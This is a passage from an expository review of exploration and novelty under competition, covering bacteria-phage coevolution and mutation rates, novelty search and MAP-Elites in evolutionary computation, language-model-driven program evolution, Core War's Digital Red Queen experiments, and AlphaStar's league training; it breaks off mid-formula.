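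- In a fluctuating pattern, parasites adapt to the most common type of host. That type becomes rarer, other types become more common, and the parasites adapt to those in turn. Two or three existing types can replace one another indefinitely.
- In an escalating pattern, both sides push the same trait further, such as a newt's toxin and a snake's resistance to it. The race can end when the trait becomes too costly or one side dies out.
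- In a chase, the host escapes by evolving a trait that the parasite has not met, and the parasite follows.

Only the last of these inherently requires a continuing supply of novelty. In the laboratory, one well-studied pair, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage phi-2, escalated for a long time and then switched to a fluctuating pattern, apparently because resistance had reduced the bacteria's fitness so much that they could no longer keep adding to it.

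### Mutation as blind exploration

A bacterium inherits its mutation rate, because its genes encode the proteins that copy and repair DNA. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage with a high rate produces more defective offspring in every generation, but it is also more likely to produce an improvement. In that sense, the mutation rate sets how much a lineage explores.

Unlike an agent that chooses what to explore, a bacterium does not pick a mutation for what it might teach, and it has no estimate of how long a discovery would stay useful. An agent that tries a bad option can return to the old one in the next round, whereas a cell with a harmful mutation passes it on to its descendants. A high mutation rate spreads when a cell that has it happens to produce a beneficial mutation, not because the rate will be useful one day. The cell's descendants inherit both the rate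 and the mutation, which biologists call hitchhiking. This works well in bacteria because they reproduce without sex, which would separate the two.

A higher mutation rate does not guarantee an advantage over a rival, either. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025) gives a rate of about one mutation per ten billion nucleotides copied for bacteria and one to eight per ten million for some phages, which is at least a thousand times as high. Yet *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014) reports that the bacterium *P. fluorescens* can become resistant to a broad range of variants of the phage phi-2 through a single mutation, while the phage seems to need several successive mutations to infect a broad range of bacteria.

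### Mutation rates with and without phages

The most direct evidence that an evolving enemy can favour exploration comes from the bacterium *P. fluorescens*. In *Coevolution with viruses drives the evolution of bacterial mutation rates*, Pál, Maciá and colleagues (2007) grew populations of it either alone or with phages that could evolve alongside it. After fewer than 200 bacterial generations, a quarter of the populations with phages had mutation rates 10 to 100 times as high as before, because genes that repair copying errors had stopped working. Mutation rates did not change significantly in any of the populations without phages.

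The populations with greatly elevated mutation rates, called mutators, were also more likely to drive their phages extinct. This suggests that mutating more often helped the bacteria, but it also means that successful exploration can remove the rival that made it worthwhile. Three quarters of the populations that faced evolving phages did not become mutators.

In *The evolution of bacterial mutation rates*, O'Brien, Rodrigues and Buckling (2013) found the same effect of phages in both a mathematical model and an experiment. They also studied populations in which cells cooperate by releasing iron-collecting molecules. Selection for this cooperation worked against mutators, but it made no difference when phages were present, because the phages reduced growth much more than cheating cells did.

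Phages do not favour mutation in every model, however. *How does feedback from phage infections influence the evolution of phase variation* (2021) simulates *Campylobacter* bacteria, in which frequent mutations switch certain genes on and off. When the simulation included phages and resistance carried no disadvantage, the switching rate fell tenfold. A resistant cell gained nothing by switching back, so the bacteria stayed resistant, the phages died out and evolution stopped.

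The test-tube result also did not hold in soil. In *Coevolution with phages does not influence the evolution of bacterial mutation rates*, Gómez and Buckling (2013) let bacteria evolve in soil with and without phages, and with and without the rest of the natural microbial community. Mutation rates rose threefold on average, but neither the phages nor the other microbes had a significant effect. Gómez and Buckling conclude that features of soil other than the bacteria's interactions with other organisms keep strong mutators from evolving, and suggest that this helps explain why such mutators are less common in soil than in some laboratories and clinics.

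A lack of coevolution is an unlikely explanation. Waters's *Evolution outside the lab* describes an earlier experiment in which bacteria and phages adapted to each other just as quickly in soil as in a test tube, though in a slightly different way. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, the difference is that *P. fluorescens* and its phage escalate in nutrient-rich broth but always follow the fluctuating pattern in soil, apparently because resistance reduces fitness more where nutrients are scarce. If old defences keep becoming useful again, bacteria need fewer new ones and gain less from a high mutation rate. That would fit Gómez and Buckling's result, but the link is a conjecture.

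Bacteria can sustain high mutation rates in natural surroundings. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice and found lineages that mutated up to 1,000 times as often as normal. These lived alongside lineages with lower rates for more than 1,000 generations. The pattern was consistent with a typical harmful mutation reducing fitness by no more than about 0.01% per generation. When mutations do so little harm, high mutation rates can persist whether or not exploration brings much benefit.

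Newer experiments have mostly counted mutations rather than measured how often they arise. *Accelerated Genomic Evolution and Divergence of Escherichia coli Under Phage Infection Stress* (2026) reports mutations at 19 places in the *E. coli* genome, 16 of which appeared only in bacteria grown with phages. Phages kill cells that lack protective mutations, so more mutations can become common enough to detect even if they arise no more often than they would without phages.

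*Trade-offs between receptor modification and fitness drive host-bacteriophage co-evolution* (2024) comes closer by comparing how often three bacterial strains produced resistant mutants. One strain produced them about 20 times as often as the others, possibly in part because it had mutations in DNA repair genes. But this rate covers only one useful kind of mutation, and it could also differ because some strains have more ways to become resistant.

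### Exploration in a constant environment

Bacteria can evolve high mutation rates without phages or a changing environment. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, has followed twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988 under constant laboratory conditions. Cells within each population still compete for the same food, but no other species is evolving against them. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* reports that six of the twelve populations had become "hypermutators" by generation 50,000, with mutation rates typically about 100 times the original.

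This increase in mutation rate lowers hypermutators' fitness by only about 1%. The ancestor had about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation, so even at 100 times that rate, about 95% of offspring have no new mutation, and only some of the mutations in the rest are harmful.

A 1% disadvantage still eliminates most hypermutators. But new ones keep appearing, because a mutation that disables any of a dozen or so large genes can create one. They make up perhaps 0.05% of a population at any time. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next mutation that takes over the population, so together they have about a 5% chance of producing it. Over 14 such takeovers, the chance that a hypermutator produces at least one of the mutations is slightly better than even.

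A hypermutator that wins is hard to displace. Once hypermutators make up half of the population, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the next winner also coming from them. A high mutation rate can therefore become established by luck and last for thousands of generations.

A high mutation rate becomes less useful as the bacteria adapt, because further improvements are smaller while harmful mutations still reduce fitness. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that a mutation in the gene *mutT* had raised the mutation rate of one of the populations about 150-fold. Two lineages then independently acquired mutations in another gene, *mutY*, that reduced the rate by about 40–60%. This lowered the fitness lost to harmful mutations from about 1% to about 0.5%.

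The rate remained far above the original, which makes sense because a partial reduction is better than a full one while some improvements are still available. Halving a hypermutator's rate removes half of the fitness loss from harmful mutations and keeps half of the supply of beneficial ones. Returning to the original rate would recover only another half a percent of fitness, but the lineage would produce about one fiftieth as many beneficial mutations as it would at the half rate. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) later showed, in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, that mutation rates had evolved differently in each of the twelve populations, through various mutations that raised or lowered them.

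This looks like a slow version of the fixed bandit problem, in which exploring becomes less valuable as less remains to discover. A difficult new environment can make exploring more valuable, even without a rival. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* (2017), *E. coli* evolved high mutation rates while adapting to ethanol, but the rates fell quickly when the ethanol concentration stayed constant.

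Mutation is also useful only up to a point. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, engineered bacteria with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times normal, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. Populations with modestly increased rates adapted faster. Some populations with the highest rate adapted less well, and their mutation rates then dropped sharply.

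### Why selection can set the mutation rate too low

The LTEE cannot show how much exploration would have been best over the long run, because nobody can rerun 50,000 generations at many mutation rates. Such reruns are possible with computer programs that copy themselves. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) studies such programs as they evolve in a simulated world called Avida. Each program has 100 instructions, copies itself with occasional errors, and runs faster if it can perform certain logical operations. Faster programs leave more offspring.

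Clune and colleagues first fixed the mutation rate at 15 different values and let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When they then let the rate evolve, it ended far below the best rate whether it started above or below it. Populations that started too high passed through the best rate on the way down.

Averaged on a logarithmic scale, populations with the best fixed rate became about 280 trillion times as fit as their ancestor. Populations with evolving rates became only about 40,000 times as fit if their rates started high, and about 17 times as fit if their rates started low.

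This happens because mutation harms lineages in every generation, while a major improvement may take hundreds of generations to appear. At 4.6 mutations per genome, only about one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy of its parent, and most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. When Clune and colleagues put programs with the best long-run mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs took over in all 50 runs within 40 generations. They could never improve again, but they had no competitors left. Firms that explore in the competing-bandits model face a similar danger, because a greedy rival can take their users before the experiments produce any benefit.

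Whether selection sets the mutation rate too low depends on the fitness landscape, a map from each possible genome to its reproductive success. On a smooth landscape, a lineage can improve one mutation at a time. A rugged landscape has valleys, where a useful combination requires several changes that are harmful until all are in place. To isolate the effect of valleys, Clune and colleagues built a simpler world in which each genome had ten positions and the environment switched between two seasons every 300 generations. With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved close to the best value. Wider valleys raised the best rate but lowered the evolved rate, leaving it orders of magnitude too low.

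A further experiment showed that the problem was the wait for a member of the lineage to cross the valley. With a wide valley, the best mutation rate was 0.24 per genome. In 250 one-season contests, lineages with this rate displaced those with a rate of 0.06 in 149 cases and lost in 24, and neither took over in the other 77. When one member of the faster-mutating lineage started on the far side of the valley, that lineage won 242 contests and lost none.

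Even with the wait, the faster mutator usually won a single contest. The mutation rate still fell over the long run because every new season gave slower mutators another chance to win. Each time one did, the next such win became more likely, because a lineage that mutates less takes longer to cross the valley.

The two seasons show that a changing environment does not necessarily protect exploration. Clune and colleagues also periodically changed which operations the original Avida world rewarded, and the evolved mutation rates were again too low, though they did not publish the data for these runs. They cite earlier work in which high mutation rates were most useful when the environment changed at an intermediate rate. Similarly, exploration with the mystery coin was most frequent when the dealer swapped it neither too rarely nor too often.

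None of these programs faced a rival species that could respond to them. Their results also depend on mutation being extremely harmful. A hypermutator in the LTEE, by contrast, produces mostly unchanged offspring and loses about 1% in fitness, so it can survive long enough to benefit from a lucky mutation.

### Parasites that made their hosts more complex

Evolving enemies can help a population evolve traits that it otherwise would not. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues added parasites to Avida. A host program had to perform at least one of nine logical functions to obtain resources. A parasite could infect any host with which it shared a function, and then took 80% of the host's computing time. Hosts earned nothing extra for difficult functions, so the only advantage of performing one was that fewer parasites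 could use it to infect them.

Zaman and colleagues measured complexity by how many elementary operations a function requires. The hardest function, EQU, requires five. It evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that never had any.

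The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, including some that few hosts still used. A host that returned to an old function was therefore likely to meet a parasite that could already exploit it. This made alternating between two simple functions, as in the fluctuating pattern, less safe than switching to an unused function, which was usually harder. To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues repeatedly picked a single resistant host and then a single parasite that could infect it. This prevented a varied parasite population from building up, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

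They also tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts. In one set of runs, the mix of parasites was fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In another, it replayed the changes from an earlier run, regardless of what the hosts did. In both cases, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than they did with parasites that evolved in response to them. A changing environment therefore increased complexity less than a rival that responded. The comparison is imperfect because the replayed parasites died out in 30 runs, compared with 12 when both sides evolved. But those extinctions are partly a result of the missing response, since hosts can more easily escape parasites that cannot adapt.

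Coevolution also changed the effects of mutations. In the most common hosts from populations with parasites, mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as frequent as in hosts without parasites. Such a mutation lets a host escape parasites in one step, rather than by gaining a new function and then losing the old one. The difference remained when Zaman and colleagues compared hosts that performed identical sets of functions. Lineages whose mutations often led to a usable alternative were more likely to survive the next parasite.

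This is consistent with Clune and colleagues' result. Zaman and colleagues fixed the mutation rate per instruction, so parasites could not select for hosts that copied themselves less accurately. Instead, the parasites selected for genomes in which the same amount of blind exploration more often produced something useful.

The rise in complexity also had a limit. When the researchers started with hosts that could perform only EQU, complexity first fell, because hosts could easily escape the parasites by switching to simpler functions. It then settled at about the same level as in runs that started with the simplest function. Parasites could keep hosts switching among the nine functions for as long as both survived, but the hosts would eventually run out of functions that no earlier host had performed.

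## Novelty search in a deceptive maze

A search can get stuck even in an unchanging environment with no rivals. Researchers in evolutionary computation call an objective deceptive if local improvements lead away from the solution. The valleys that Clune and colleagues built into their fitness landscapes posed this problem. A Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when pulled, poses it too, because people have to push their fingers further in to get free. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the finger trap to introduce an unusual remedy, which is to stop measuring progress and reward whatever is new.

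The tests of novelty search used a simulated robot in mazes. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steers it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 250 such networks, breeds from those with the highest scores and replaces the rest. The usual score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. But the mazes have dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one would have to move away from the goal to get around the wall, and a network that does only the first part of this detour gets a lower score, so it leaves no offspring.

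In a bandit problem, an agent explores because it doesn't know how much reward each option gives. In the maze, each robot's score is exact, but it misleads the search because it doesn't measure how well the robot's descendants might do.

### The algorithm

Novelty search replaces the score and leaves the rest of the evolutionary algorithm as it was.

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in the maze is just the point where it ends up.
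2. Measure the distance from that point to the end points of the other robots in the population and of earlier robots in an archive.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest of these points. The result is the robot's novelty score. Lehman and Stanley use squared distances.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest scores and repeat.

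The goal matters only for deciding when to stop.

Suppose k is 3 and the goal is at (5, 12), behind a wall. Four earlier robots ended at (5, 7), (6, 8), (5, 10) and (1, 1). Robot A ends at (5, 8), in the dead end. The squared distances to its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 4, so its novelty is 2. Robot B ends at (2, 4), in a corridor that no earlier robot entered. Its three smallest squared distances are 10, 18 and 32, so its novelty is 20. Robot A is 4 units from the goal and robot B is about 8.5. A goal-directed search would breed from A, while novelty search would breed from B.

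Robot B's advantage is temporary, because once three other robots have ended within one unit of (2, 4), the next robot to end there scores at most 1. Novelty search therefore changes the payoffs even though the maze stays the same. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) point out in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that the same individual gets different scores in different generations.

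### Results in the maze and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with goal-directed search and with random selection, in which each robot gets a random score. They ran each method 40 times in a medium and a hard maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run. In the hard maze, the path to the goal passes through areas with much lower scores than the dead ends.

| Method | Medium maze solved | Average number of robots tested | Hard maze solved |
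|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Goal-directed search | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search tested about 35,000 robots on average in its successful runs in the hard maze. Goal-directed search did no better in that maze than random selection. Since random selection also ignores the goal, ignoring the goal cannot by itself explain why novelty search succeeded.

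Deception gives a search reason to explore even in a fixed world without rivals. That reason disappears once the search finds a way to the goal, much as exploration fades in a fixed bandit problem.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Early controllers fall over. A search that rewards distance favours those that fall the farthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way until the robot has used up the easy ways to fall. Over 50 runs, its best robots walked 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 meters for goal-directed search. The best single robot walked 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 meters with goal-directed search.

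This comparison is less controlled than the one in the maze. Novelty search used the robot's position at every second, while goal-directed search used only the total distance. Novelty search also partly rewarded distance, because a robot that walks much farther than any before it automatically gets a high novelty score.

### What counts as new

Lehman and Stanley removed two walls of the hard maze so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always end up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Goal-directed search also did poorly, succeeding in 2 of 100.

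The search did not take significantly longer even when Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which meant comparing robots on 400 numbers. A rough description often worked too. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only each robot's final square, the search took about three times as long but still found the goal. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its final distance from the goal. Robots in quite different parts of the maze then counted as the same, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

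Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, propose as a general rule that a description should treat two solutions as the same if their descendants have similar prospects. In one test, a solution consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, all starting in the same corner. The task was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three were irrelevant. When the description included only the first point, the search needed about 63,000 attempts. When it also included two irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million attempts, and with all three, 29 had not.

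The grid was symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a position and its mirror image were equally promising. Treating them as the same behaviour reduced the average to about 27,000 attempts. Kistemaker and Whiteson then paired positions that mirrored each other across the other diagonal instead. This left just as many distinct behaviours, but the goal now counted as the same behaviour as the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

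Their rule was harder to apply in mazes. In the medium maze, recording only the final position worked better than recording eight positions along the way, and in the hard maze the choice made no difference. In a star-shaped maze, eight positions worked much better, which they had not predicted. They concede that finding a good description may be as difficult as solving the original problem. The designer has to think about the goal when deciding what counts as new, even though novelty search ignores it when scoring a robot.

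### Covering the space

According to Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, novelty search in the long run behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. An engineer can generate random networks, but many of them may leave the robot in the same few places, while novelty search gradually evens out the coverage.

The outer walls matter because they limit the area where robots can end up. In a simplified calculation, if the goal takes up a thousandth of that area, uniform sampling reaches it after 1,000 attempts on average, however misleading the direct route is. If an opening in the wall makes the area a hundred times larger, the average rises to 100,000. A real search takes longer because it also has to evolve networks that can reach each place.

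A search that rewards only novelty can still run out of new behaviours. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand studies simplified versions whose archives spread out to cover the space with efficiently spaced points. Once every possible behaviour lies close to a stored one, no more behaviours count as new. Lehman and Stanley note that a search in the maze could continue indefinitely if ever smaller differences between end points counted as novel, but they admit that the results would not interest a human observer.

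Novelty search also affects what mutations do. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) shows that it favours individuals whose offspring can behave quite differently from them. This pressure continues even when the space of behaviours is bounded, because the novelty of each region keeps changing. Parasites had a similar effect on the host programs studied by Zaman and colleagues, where mutations more often replaced one function with another. In novelty search, the changing score is enough to produce such a pressure without an enemy.

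### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search applies no pressure to improve a solution after finding it. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its results with an ordinary goal-directed search. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and progress toward the goal produced more exact ones.

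Adding the two scores can bring back the original problem, because the search again concentrates on whatever region is currently best. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes a family of algorithms that avoid this by comparing each solution only with similar ones. A well-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, and an archive keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. The algorithm mutates a stored solution, tests the result and finds its cell. It keeps the new solution if the cell is empty or if the solution already there performs worse.

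For example, suppose walking robots are sorted into cells by how often they use their left leg. The best robot in the 20% cell walks 3 meters, and the best in the 60% cell walks 9 meters. A new robot in the 20% cell that walks 4 meters replaces the first robot, even though it walks less than half as far as the second. A single ranking of all the robots might eliminate it, along with any descendants that would have walked more than 9 meters. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare this to keeping both fast ants and fast cheetahs, which would be impossible if ants had to outrun cheetahs.

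The trouble in the maze came largely from ranking all robots on one scale. The 2011 results seemed to suggest that pursuing an objective is itself the problem, but MAP-Elites uses the objective in every comparison within a cell, and a weak solution can still survive and serve as a stepping stone if it is the best of its kind. *Quality Diversity* reports, however, that with some choices of description, algorithms like MAP-Elites also fail to find the best solutions to very deceptive problems.

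A varied archive can also help when conditions change. *Quality Diversity* mentions a robot that can adapt to different kinds of damage by using a collection of walking styles that MAP-Elites assembled. Exploring before the damage reduces the need to explore afterwards. Researchers have also used MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight one another in the game Core War.

### The search explores, but the robot need not

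In novelty search, novelty determines which networks reproduce. The robot receives no reward for visiting new places in the maze, and Lehman and Stanley report that successful robots typically went straight through. Selecting only for novelty can therefore produce a robot that doesn't seek novelty. Lehman and Stanley relate their method to research on artificial curiosity, but point out that novelty search works over generations.

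The reward for novelty was also a means of finding robots that could reach the goal, so the researchers checked whether each one did.

Novelty search can also help evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes. Lehman and Stanley cite two independent papers from 2009 in which rewarding novel behaviour had this effect, one by Sebastian Risi and colleagues and the other by Andrea Soltoggio and Ben Jones. Learning can be hard to evolve by rewarding success alone.

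Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left and right. Only one side has a reward, which changes sides every ten trials. A robot that always turns left gets the reward half the time. One that repeats its choice after a success and switches after a failure gets it in nine trials out of ten. One that switches after a success and repeats its choice after a failure gets it in only one trial out of ten. Reversing this last robot's responses would turn it from the worst into the best, but a goal-directed search would discard it and keep the left-turning robot, which never learns. Novelty search could keep the worst robot because it behaves differently from the one that always turns left.

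The successful learner adapts whenever the reward moves, but it has no preference for novelty either. It switches sides because its last choice failed. If developers have to reward novelty to train a capable agent, that alone does not show the agent will be curious.

### Predators and prey

In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) tested whether a reward for novelty is still useful when two coevolving populations keep presenting each other with new challenges. They simulated robots in a closed arena, where predators had 100 seconds to touch the prey and the prey tried to escape. The researchers selected each population for success, for novelty, or for novelty among the more successful half of the population. They described behaviour by the length of the chase, the robot's speed, and its average distances from the opponent and the nearest wall.

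The table shows averages over 30 runs. Success is the share of trials that the best robot won in a final tournament against the best opponents from all the runs. Coverage is higher when a population's behaviour is spread more evenly over the possibilities.

| Selection of predators / prey | Predator success | Prey success | Predator coverage | Prey coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success / success | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
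| Novelty / novelty | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Novelty / success | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Success / novelty | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Novelty among the better half, both | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Competition alone did not keep the populations exploring. When both populations were selected for success, 23 of 30 runs settled on predators that chased the prey at full speed. Only one run explored two kinds of ambush that worked about as well, including waiting by a wall until the prey came near. Gomes and colleagues explain that coevolving populations can fall into a "mediocre stable state", in which they appear to compete but keep repeating a limited set of strategies without discovering anything new.

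Rewarding novelty produced more variety, including the ambushes, but did not significantly improve the best robots. Selecting both populations only for novelty made the best robots significantly worse. Prey selected for novelty had a success rate of 0.46 against predators selected for success, and 0.37 against predators selected for novelty. Strong opponents seem to have steered the search toward useful behaviour, even though nobody rewarded the prey for escaping.

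### Language models that write the mutations

Lehman, Stanley and others proposed in 2022 that a large language model could write the mutations for an evolutionary algorithm that evolves programs. A model can make a sensible change where a random mutation would usually break the program, but it may also keep making the same changes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. They compared the structure of the programs, ignoring details such as whether an instruction referred to left or right. In 87% of these chains of rewrites, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Conventional random mutation did not converge to a comparable degree.

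This suggests that such a search may need an extra push toward new forms. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, had 15 language models improve solutions to eight tasks, such as planning routes and packing bins, the models that produced more novel solutions did not end up with better ones. The most successful models made frequent small improvements, and novelty helped only while the search stayed close to good solutions.

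But Zhang and colleagues measured novelty without rewarding it, and their algorithm kept only the highest-scoring solutions. An unusual but weak solution therefore had little chance of leading to better ones. Novelty search and MAP-Elites are designed to give such solutions that chance. Zhang and colleagues also used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

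*ExTra* (2026) tests a reward for novelty directly by training a language model with one reward for correct answers and another for answers that differ from others. With a moderate weight on novelty, the model was more likely to be right on a single attempt and to find at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. With five times that weight, its performance fell substantially.

Measuring novelty by the meaning of answers worked better than comparing short sequences of words, by one percentage point for single attempts and five points for 16 attempts. *ExTra* attributes this to paraphrases, which can use new words for much the same reasoning. As in the maze, a poor description of behaviour rewards differences that don't matter.

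Other recent systems also combine exploration with improvement. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025), a search was highly effective when the language model received two prompts, one to refine the best algorithm so far and one to write an entirely new one. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), choosing programs to modify based on both their score and their number of offspring worked better than always choosing the highest-scoring program.

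Dharna and colleagues reintroduce competition with a game called Car Tag, in which one program steers a pursuer, another steers an evader, and a language model keeps rewriting both. One version of their method is designed only to improve each program, another only to find new strategies. A third combines the two goals as MAP-Elites does, but the designer doesn't have to define the cells. Instead, the algorithm finds the stored programs most similar to a new one and asks the language model whether the new one is truly different. If so, the new program is added to the archive. If not, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better.

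The combined version performed best overall. In Car Tag, both this version and the one that searched only for improvement produced programs that beat strong human designs. Deception may hinder this kind of search less, because a language model can replace one strategy with a completely different one in a single step, without passing through the weaker programs in between.

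## Programs and game-playing agents trained against changing opponents

Developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, in which an agent competes against itself or earlier versions of itself. The agent's opponents improve as it does, so nobody has to design harder tests. If competition keeps exploration valuable, agents trained this way should keep finding new strategies throughout training. Some do, at least for a while, but others cycle among strategies they already know or settle on one that works against nearly every opponent.

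### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a convenient place to observe this. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share a block of computer memory and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior tries to crash its opponents by writing invalid instructions into the memory they occupy. The memory does not separate code from data, so warriors can also copy themselves and rewrite their own code. Human players have written some warriors that attack random addresses and others that scan the memory for opponents.

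*Digital Red Queen*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Sakana AI and MIT, describes an algorithm that uses a language model to evolve warriors. The algorithm, named after Van Valen's hypothesis, starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it. The third warrior has to do well against the first two, the fourth against the first three, and so on.

In each round, the language model (GPT-4.1 mini) writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and simulated battles determine their scores. A battle between two warriors awards 2 points at a steady rate, split equally among the warriors still running. If one crashes a quarter of the way through, it ends with 0.25 points and the survivor with 1.75. A MAP-Elites archive groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each group. The best warrior of the round then joins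 the list of opponents and never changes again.

For comparison, the researchers first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. An unevolved warrior from the language model defeated only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human warriors were beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Each search had found the weakness of one opponent, and most of what it found didn't work against the others.

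### Ninety-six lineages

The researchers then ran the algorithm for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. They tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones that the search had not used as opponents. Warriors from later rounds beat or tied more of these than warriors from earlier rounds did. One evolved warrior defeated 80% of the human-written warriors, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong result. Changing opponents may not explain all of the improvement, because each round started from earlier winners, so later warriors were also the product of more search.

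The warriors also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all 317 human-written warriors, and these scores grew more similar across the 96 runs, even though every run had started from a different warrior. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The best warriors tended to start many parallel processes, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop all of them to win.

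The convergence is weak, however. It fits a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same amount of change, and full convergence would take an enormous number of rounds. Some runs did not converge at all, and the trend appears only in statistics across many runs.

Within each run, behaviour also changed less and less from one round to the next. Part of this decline comes from the method, although it resembles the way exploration fades in a fixed bandit problem. Each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half for the second to a tenth for the tenth, so it changes the task less, however original it is.

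Exploration still mattered to the search. When the researchers replaced the MAP-Elites archive with one that kept only the single best warrior, the search did significantly worse in every round, especially the later ones. This is probably because a warrior that can handle many opponents is harder to find than one that can handle a few. So a longer list of rivals can make variety more valuable to the search even as the winners become more alike.

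### Going round in circles

Agents in self-play can also keep changing indefinitely without improving. In Core War, one warrior may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. When each new warrior had to fight as many as ten predecessors instead of only the latest one, the number of these three-way cycles among the winners of different rounds fell by 77%.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows why memory makes such a difference. Suppose the game had a fourth option that beat each of the other three but earned only 0.1 points, whereas an ordinary win earned 1 point. A player who prepares only for the last opponent never picks the fourth option. Paper earns 1 against rock, scissors earns 1 against paper and rock earns 1 against scissors, so the player cycles through those three forever. But a player who has to face rock, paper and scissors equally often averages 0 with any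 of them and 0.1 with the fourth option, so this player switches to the fourth option and has no reason to leave it.

Like bacteria and phages in the fluctuating pattern, a player who cycles through the same strategies keeps changing but discovers nothing new after the first cycle. Rock always beats scissors, so a player who remembers this does not need to explore to rediscover it.

Digital Red Queen pushes harder toward an all-round strategy than many real rivalries would, because it keeps every old opponent in the competition. A firm only has to deal with its current competitors, and a strategy that nobody uses any more can become profitable again. The old warriors also cannot change in response to the new ones. As a next step, Sakana AI suggests letting many warriors evolve at the same time. This might well change the results, since hosts in the Avida experiments became more complex with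 parasites that could respond to them than with replayed parasites.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind faced cycles on a much larger scale when it built AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that plain self-play learns quickly but may cycle indefinitely.

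The usual remedy is to train against all earlier versions of the agent, chosen at random. This wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar therefore met its difficult opponents more often. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, the chance of facing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

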